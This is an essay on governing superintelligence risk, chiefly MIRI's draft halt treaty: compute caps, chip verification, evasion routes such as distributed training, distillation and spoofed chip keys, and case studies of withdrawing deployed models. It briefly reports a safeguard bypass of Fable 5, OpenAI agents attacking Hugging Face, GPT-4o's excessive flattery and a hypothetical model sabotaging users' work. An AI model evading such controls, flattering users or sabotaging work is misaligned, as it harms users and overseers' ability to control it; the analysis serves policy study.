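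The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes enforcement in unusual detail. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and would at first be the council's only members. A technical body would coordinate inspections and keep records, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

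The draft has four main limits:

| Limit | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep any larger cluster in a declared, monitored facility |
| Monitored training | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Governments ban larger runs |
| All training | 10^24 FLOP | Governments ban larger runs |

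The H100 is an Nvidia chip that planners use as a unit of computing speed. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At half their peak speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster would therefore be too slow to be much use for breaking the highest limit, whereas 10,000 H100s could break it in little more than a day. The unmonitored cluster could reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks, so that limit would be harder to enforce.

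The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, at least 100 times the cap. The institute chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better methods achieve more with the same compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found other proposals, one with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and two with caps of 10^27. A cap of 10^27 would limit future growth but would probably not have stopped any developer in early 2026.

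Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. They would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

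An appendix to the draft treaty sets a slower timetable. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest after two years. This timetable conflicts with the 120-day deadline but is more believable, because small clusters are much harder to find.

The coalition would track new chips from the factory to the data center. If it could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, and the council could limit annual production to keep any country from stockpiling chips. People could keep using existing AI models, but if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

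A cap on compute does not stop progress by itself, because researchers can find ways to build more capable models with the same amount of compute. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods designed to evade inspection. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialized uses could get exemptions.

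A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the offending project.

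This procedure has a serious gap. The council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would learn something from the refusal but would then have to rely on its own spies.

The institute does not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In its example of a staged approach, the United States and China first make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They then set up secure communication channels and give each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems. The planned hotline for AI incidents would belong to this second stage. They adopt the limits only after testing the verification methods together.

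### Finding chips and checking their use

No single method can both find hidden chips and show what known ones are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the options and concluded that most needed years of research, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. The main methods compare as follows:

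| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Chips sold or smuggled before tracking began | Sales records exist, but governments would need a shared register |
| Satellite images | Large data centers | Small or disguised ones | Usable now |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Sites with their own generators, or sites that resemble other industries | Usable now if utilities cooperate |
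| On-site inspections | The number of chips and whether any leave | Sites nobody has declared or suspected | Usable now if governments allow access |
| Repeating declared work | False reports of what chips did | Work on undeclared chips | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location and perhaps its use | Older chips and chips someone has tampered with | Secure versions need years of development |
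| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and secret research | Small teams whose members stay loyal | Usable now |

Satellites are good at detecting large data centers because their cooling equipment is distinctive. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which the sample contained only four.

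Power records have a similar weakness. AI chips use electricity at a steady rate day and night, but so do aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of those sites, but not the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power as 100 AI chips.

Sales records narrow the search for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. They do not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

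A hidden site of that size could exceed the cap within hours or days, but the cap is far below the compute used to train frontier models. A site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months to match a run of 10^26 FLOP, and one with 100,000 would need 12 days. The chance of catching a violator therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous model requires, and that amount is falling.

At a known site, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about changes to the weights, while a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting groups of, for example, 128 chips by cables too slow for joint training but fast enough for answering users. The method would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and should work better against pretraining than against reinforcement learning,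 where much of the computation resembles normal use.

On-chip mechanisms would be less intrusive than inspectors. For example, a chip's response times to servers in different places could show roughly where it is. But the chip would be identified by a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Versions that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, according to the institute's 2025 draft. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that this work still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore depend on inspectors with access to the buildings.

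### How long a cap would last

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed cap becomes less protective every year. Suppose that a dangerous model needs R times as much compute today as the cap allows, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The cap stops preventing dangerous models after

t = ln R / ln g

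years. If R is 100 and g is 3, the answer is 4.2 years. The draft treaty's authors use the threefold rate, and 100 is roughly the ratio between the largest runs of early 2026 and their cap. But a dangerous model might need much more compute than those runs used, or less.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects measured rates. Across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, the cap would last 4.7 years. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the cap could last from 2.5 to 7.9 years.

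These data end in 2023, and later estimates differ enormously. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year if training data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* puts it at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and suggests that much of it comes from better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability level falls. Its figure of 60 depends partly on a subjective weighting of different capability levels.

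| Estimate | Yearly gain | Life of a cap 100 times too low for a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 9.8 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI, upper figure | 10 times | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 years |

Gundlach's rate is too low for this purpose, because someone evading a cap would use better data as well as better algorithms. MIRI's estimate is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but it is the least certain of the four. The pretraining rate of 2.7 is the best documented, though a cautious government would plan for the cap to fail sooner than that rate implies.

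A halt might itself slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for runs of 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A run of 10^16 FLOP is tiny, so the 20-fold figure doesn't apply to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the reasoning does. If nobody is allowed to train larger models, some of the expected savings will never appear.

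AI could instead speed up efficiency gains. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is of capability, not training efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the cap would last 2.3 years instead of 4.7.

None of these rates measures how fast AI gets cheaper to use. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold each year. It would be a mistake to put 13 into the formula, which would give 1.8 years, because prices also fall when hardware improves or sellers accept lower profits. A developer can even lower the price by using more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run.

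Regulators could lower the cap as methods improved. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore weaken the agreement by refusing to approve lower caps. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. If methods became 2.7 times as efficient each year, then after 2.8 years a single H100 could do the work of 16 today. Soon after that, inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

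### Ways around the cap

The draft estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a large secret project if one organization had them all, though they are probably scattered among many buyers. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the problem would shrink if governments tracked all new ones. But as training becomes more efficient, the surviving chips can do more.

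Governments themselves might hide chips. Barnett warns that a country expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, and that armies may refuse to let foreign inspectors into secret data centers. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The United States and China would both want that exception, and each would have reason to suspect the other of abusing it.

A cheat could also divide one training run among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single large cluster. The draft would ban this by counting them as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover the arrangement. Internet companies could look for unusual data transfers between the sites, although a competent cheat might disguise them. Frontier AI companies still publish research on making this kind of training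 more efficient.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model may learn many of the stronger model's abilities with far less compute than it took to develop them originally. The draft's limits appear to count only the calculations that adjust the new model's weights, not those used to generate the stronger model's outputs. Since people could keep using models trained before the halt, they would have plenty of strong models to distill. Distillation is better at spreading existing abilities than at creating new ones, so it is less of a threat to a halt than to an attempt to keep dangerous abilities from certain people.

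Inspectors could look for distillation in runs large enough to need approval. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training data with software that detects AI-written text, if the rules limit the use of such text. It also suggests checking approved runs for unfamiliar methods, because a team might make discoveries on secret chips and then need a large, monitored cluster to use them. Neither check would cover runs too small to be monitored.

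New methods could arrive suddenly. By one estimate cited in the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach unrelated to current methods might need so little compute that counting chips would be pointless.

That is the reason for restricting research, which many people would find the hardest part of the plan to accept. The draft estimates that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A few researchers with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect, and officials would have to decide which mathematical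 ideas people may pursue and publish.

The institute accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that leaving it unrestricted would be worse, because unchecked progress would eventually require governments to monitor consumer computers. This is a good argument if the halt has to last for decades. For a pause of a year or two, a government could set the cap well below the danger level and leave research unrestricted, though it would lose some of its safety margin.

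The draft is most out of date on AI that does research. It would let people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026 clearly could. Interviewing human researchers does little good if a company can give the forbidden work to agents. Barnett argues that if models could substantially speed up AI research, it would be necessary to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. That would be a far larger job, since it would include small clusters that the draft leaves alone.

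### Ending the halt

The paper proposing the draft treaty suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods work, and once strong controls on misuse are in place. It also suggests that development resume under a single, internationally monitored project.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how such an agreement could end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed defined what would count as achieving its purpose, so negotiators would have little to copy. He compared seven approaches by how accurately each would reflect the real danger, how easily countries could verify it, how much freedom it would leave them, and whether it had worked before.

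A fixed end date for the halt is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it may arrive before anyone has made AI safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that larger models would be safe, because models below the cap may be harmless while those above it are not. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause an accident on purpose. Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's preparations would reflect the danger most accurately, but experts disagree about how to measure it.

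He therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would work out conditions for raising the cap that address the risks of AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the member countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If they agreed, they would raise the cap gradually as AI met the conditions. Developers and inspectors could then study somewhat stronger models before anyone trained much stronger ones, which should reduce the jump in capability when a halt ends.

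What happens if countries disagree may matter more than the conditions for resuming training. Under Finke's plan, a country that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Under the institute's draft, the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place forever by vetoing any change. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will prefer the risk of permanent restrictions, while someone who thinks the danger is modest will prefer the risk that the agreement lapses.

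The two plans also differ on countries that leave early. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. He assumes that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and that members would want time to respond. The institute would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A country that kept 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP within two weeks of leaving.

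A country's departure would be much safer for everyone else if it surrendered its chips, but a country that has decided to race is unlikely to do so voluntarily. The draft mentions switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Either would give rivals the power to disable a country's computers, and both would need hardware that can resist a determined government.

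### Enforcement by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argued that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project if it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It might hack the training run or, if that failed, attack the data center. Since each side would expect this, neither would dare seek dominance. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

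This approach is attractive because it could work between governments that don't trust each other. They wouldn't have to admit inspectors or agree on a FLOP limit. But it would not be a halt, because every country could keep training more capable models as long as no rival felt threatened enough to attack. Companies could still lose control of a model that gave no country an obvious advantage.

The threat also depends on knowing when to act. A satellite can show that a data center exists, but not whether its owner is training a superintelligence or an ordinary commercial model. The draft, by contrast, sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and provides for inspectors to check who has exceeded it. Without either, a government could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Fear of attack would also encourage countries to hide their chips and spread them out, which would make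 any later treaty harder to verify.

The draft treaty authorizes sabotage and military strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that never signed. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other measures have to come first. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. That promise would be hard to keep if one nuclear power bombed another's data center, and it would not bind countries outside the agreement.

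The treaty's advantage is that it gives governments many chances to settle a dispute before it comes to that. Inspectors can clear up a false alarm, and a country that complies can keep using its existing AI. Deterrence by sabotage could still help a treaty by making cheating riskier, but it would be a poor substitute.

An attack on a data center has to come before the training run ends, because after that someone may already have copied the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

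## Why AI already in use is hard to withdraw

A halt on training would leave every existing model in place, including the ones that had made people want a halt. Removing those models would require a reversal, which is sometimes easy. A company can switch off a hosted model in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded or erase what researchers know about training. People also lose more when AI is withdrawn the longer they have used it.

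### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

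Collingridge called the second half of the problem entrenchment: other things adjust to a technology until nobody can remove it without changing them too. He didn't think this made control hopeless, but because people foresee so badly, he advised them to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to correct. By that standard, a hosted model is a much better choice than an equally capable open-weight one, because its developer can still change or withdraw it after release.

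Critics mainly object that the dilemma overstates how ignorant people are at the start and how helpless they are later. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt questioned its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The history of AI supports the objection about knowledge. Wiener explained in 1960 how people might lose control of a fast machine that learns, decades before anyone could build a dangerous one. People disagreed about whether his warning was true, and more foresight would not necessarily have settled the disagreement. How much control people have over a model later depends largely on how its developer chooses to release it, as the cases below show.

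### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

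The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as the makings of a cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, reporting that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withdrew Fable 5 but left the ability that had alarmed the government available in other models.

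The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often than before. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

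Users lost little, because the models were three days old and Anthropic's older ones kept working. The greater harm was to trust. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports a technology industry source's prediction that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could disable it. The industry sells AI, but the prediction is plausible, since a foreign hospital using the models would have had no warning and nobody to appeal to.

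The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Rozenshtein, the United States had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Someone who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also identifies problems with other powers the government might have used.

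Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably impose such controls on another company that did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, run under a framework the administration has not published. A government needs a fast power of this kind to withdraw dangerous models. Without published criteria, though, it can use the same power against a company it dislikes, and the Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when the letter arrived.

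Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and it has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. To make a withdrawal permanent, a government would have to get every copy deleted and then verify that none remained. An inspector can confirm that a service is off by trying to use it, but has no comparable test for a file that someone may have copied to an offline drive.

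### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI on March 31, 2023. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

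The block came suddenly and affected only Italy, so economists could use it as an experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the Mondays and Tuesdays immediately before and after the block. Before it, users in Italy and the other countries published finished software at similar rates through the day. Italian users' output fell by about half on the first two working days after the block, then recovered.

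Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the recovery to workarounds. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and the Tor network hides a user's location. After the block, Italians searched more for such tools and used Tor more. Output had not fallen on the weekend, and one of their explanations is that programmers at home already had a VPN or could easily install one.

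The drop of one half is a poor measure of how much programmers depended on ChatGPT, because it covers two days and most programmers publish finished software only occasionally. Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They found that without ChatGPT, experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared Italy with France and Portugal, found that Italian programmers' productivity fell 8.7% over a short period around the block. It suggested that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 finding about less experienced programmers.

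At most, one can say that Italy's block on ChatGPT reduced programmers' output, probably by well under half. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. By 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar block would presumably do more damage.

*Beyond Code* also shows that searches for "VPN" in Italy rose during the block and fell back to their earlier level afterward, which suggests that some people were trying to get around it. Using a VPN works only if the service is still running in another country. It would not have helped when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, because Fable 5 was not available to the public in any country.

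### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI discovered in August 2025 that users may resist losing a model even when they get a better one. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o, which had been the main model in ChatGPT since May 2024. The AI available to the public became more capable, so this was not a reversal in the sense used here, but many users were furious. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others wrote that they had lost a friend.

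Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI tried again more slowly, announcing on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users that month, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. They protested too, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back.

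The strength of the protest did not show that GPT-4o was good for the protesters. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. Families later sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides. People who rely on a chatbot for company may be the most hurt by its removal and also the most at risk if it stays available.

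OpenAI succeeded the second time because most users had already moved to newer models. Any developer can retire a model by offering a better one and waiting for users to switch. A government that wants people to have less capable AI than before cannot use this method, and it should expect far more people to react as users did in August 2025.

### Weights that anyone can download

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, to researchers who applied for access. Someone posted them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not delete copies on people's own computers. Developers have since published the weights of many stronger models on purpose, and they cannot take those back either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also remove the safeguards from such models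 by training them a little further.

According to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), Meta and the French company Mistral led the release of open models in 2023, and Chinese developers have supplied most of the important ones since 2025, including DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Some open models come with licenses that forbid certain uses, and Google's terms for early versions of its Gemma model let the company restrict use remotely. Lambert notes many of these terms have not been tested in court. Even a valid license only gives the developer grounds to sue a user it can identify.

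How much a government could achieve by withdrawing hosted models depends on how far open-weight ones trail them.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Distance behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at any time since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
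| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of benchmarks. The earlier overall figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the cybersecurity figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these figures understate how far open-weight models trail the strongest existing AI, because developers have better models that they have not released.

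Judging by Raschka's dates, a permanent ban on Fable 5 might have been effective for only months. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and scored below 337, a level that no public closed model reached until Fable 5.1. On November 4, 148 days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, so anyone could download a model that scored higher than the one the government had withdrawn. Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, which was the government's concern, so by that measure the ban might have stayed effective into December or January.

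The delay might have lasted longer still if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, because they would have had no Fable 5 to learn from. Several of them deny relying on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, because American companies had improved their defenses against distillation and the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Withdrawing one hosted model would still only delay the spread of its abilities. To stop the spread, a government would also need to prevent the next open-weight release.

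### Who can run them

Few people have the equipment to run the largest open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one popular program for running it calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla, the Firefox developer, favors open models but described Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

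The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored building. Eight GB300s, which are roughly as fast as 20 H100s, would exceed that limit, so inspectors could find some of the people running the largest models. But users can also run these models very slowly from ordinary computer memory, with no AI chips to count. Smaller models also keep improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

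Download counts are large but hard to interpret. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads, but a company's servers may download the same file each time they start up. Usage figures are more informative. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that each model processes. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, open-weight models led there in tokens but not in the number of requests.

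These figures also show where a government could apply pressure. Someone who uses Kimi K3 through OpenRouter is using a hosted service, even though the weights are public. If governments ordered hosting companies to drop a model and websites to stop distributing it, most casual users would lose it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But companies, governments and criminals with their own servers would keep their copies, and they are the users who matter most if a model is dangerous because it can hack.

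In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese developers of copying American models and hinted that it might forbid US companies to use Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter opposing limits on open models. Microsoft and IBM signed it, Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week, according to @IT's Japanese report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticized the campaign but agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, objecting only to exempting open models from safety rules.

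Kimi K3 was days old and hardly anyone depended on it yet, but thousands of businesses had built products on models like it. Collingridge would have called this dependence entrenchment.

Some objectors had good reasons unrelated to profit. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests because a request to analyze an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model. GLM also helps attackers. In tests that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. But withdrawing GLM would take it from defenders first, because law-abiding companies would comply.

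### Methods and skilled people

Even if governments could erase every copy of every recent model, people could still train new ones. Researchers have published the design of the transformer, the main training methods and, for some smaller models, everything needed to reproduce the training. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason, and other groups reproduced parts of the method within weeks.

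Engineers learn a lot from experience that published papers leave out, such as why a large training run fails after three weeks or which data to throw away, and they pass much of it on by working together. If nobody trained a large model for 20 years, some of that skill would disappear, and anyone starting again would have to relearn it. But any surviving model that can program could help them, and in the novel *Erewhon* the antiquarians managed with broken machine parts.

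No government could remove the knowledge of how to train AI models without controlling what scientists read and say. It would not need to if it could keep large numbers of chips from the people who have that knowledge. Dismantling models without halting training would achieve little, because developers could replace them within months.

### Work that depends on AI

According to Mozilla, 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI models by July 2026, and 57% used open ones. Adoption can mean that a bank runs its fraud checks on a model, or that its staff occasionally ask one to shorten an email. How hard it is for a company to stop using AI depends on how it uses it.

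On February 27, 2026, after a dispute over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the military had been using Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic took only hours to switch off a model in June, but its largest customers could not rearrange their work that fast, even under orders from the president and with several competing suppliers available. Anthropic sued. One court permanently blocked a key part of the action against the company, but an appeals court let the Defense Department continue removing its products.

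People can also lose the skills they would need to do without AI. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not account for, so AI may not explain the whole drop. If AI caused any of the drop, switching it off would leave patients worse off for a while than if the clinics had never introduced it.

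Programmers face a similar problem with code that AI has written. The code keeps running after the model is withdrawn, but someone has to repair it, and that person may never have understood it.

Most of this dependence is on AI in general, not on a particular model. Someone who lost Fable 5 in June could use Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI, so withdrawing one model causes little disruption. If governments withdrew every model above some level of ability, users would have no comparable model to switch to, and the disruption would grow much faster than the number of models removed.

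### Which withdrawals could work

| What is withdrawn | Who could do it | What would remain | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model, everywhere | Its developer, or a government with authority over the developer | The weights, and rival models | Customers' trust |
| A hosted model in one country | That country's regulator | Access through VPNs | A short disruption |
| All hosted models above some level of ability | The United States and China together | Open-weight models | Work that has no substitute |
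| An open-weight model | Nobody completely, though governments could stop companies from hosting it | Private copies | Lost tools for defenders and researchers |
| Methods and skills | Nobody | Nearly everything | Censorship of science |

A single hosted model can be withdrawn quickly, as the events of June 2026 showed, though the case for withdrawal then was weak. The ability is still worth having, because a developer that finds a model sabotaging its users' work should be able to withdraw it that night.

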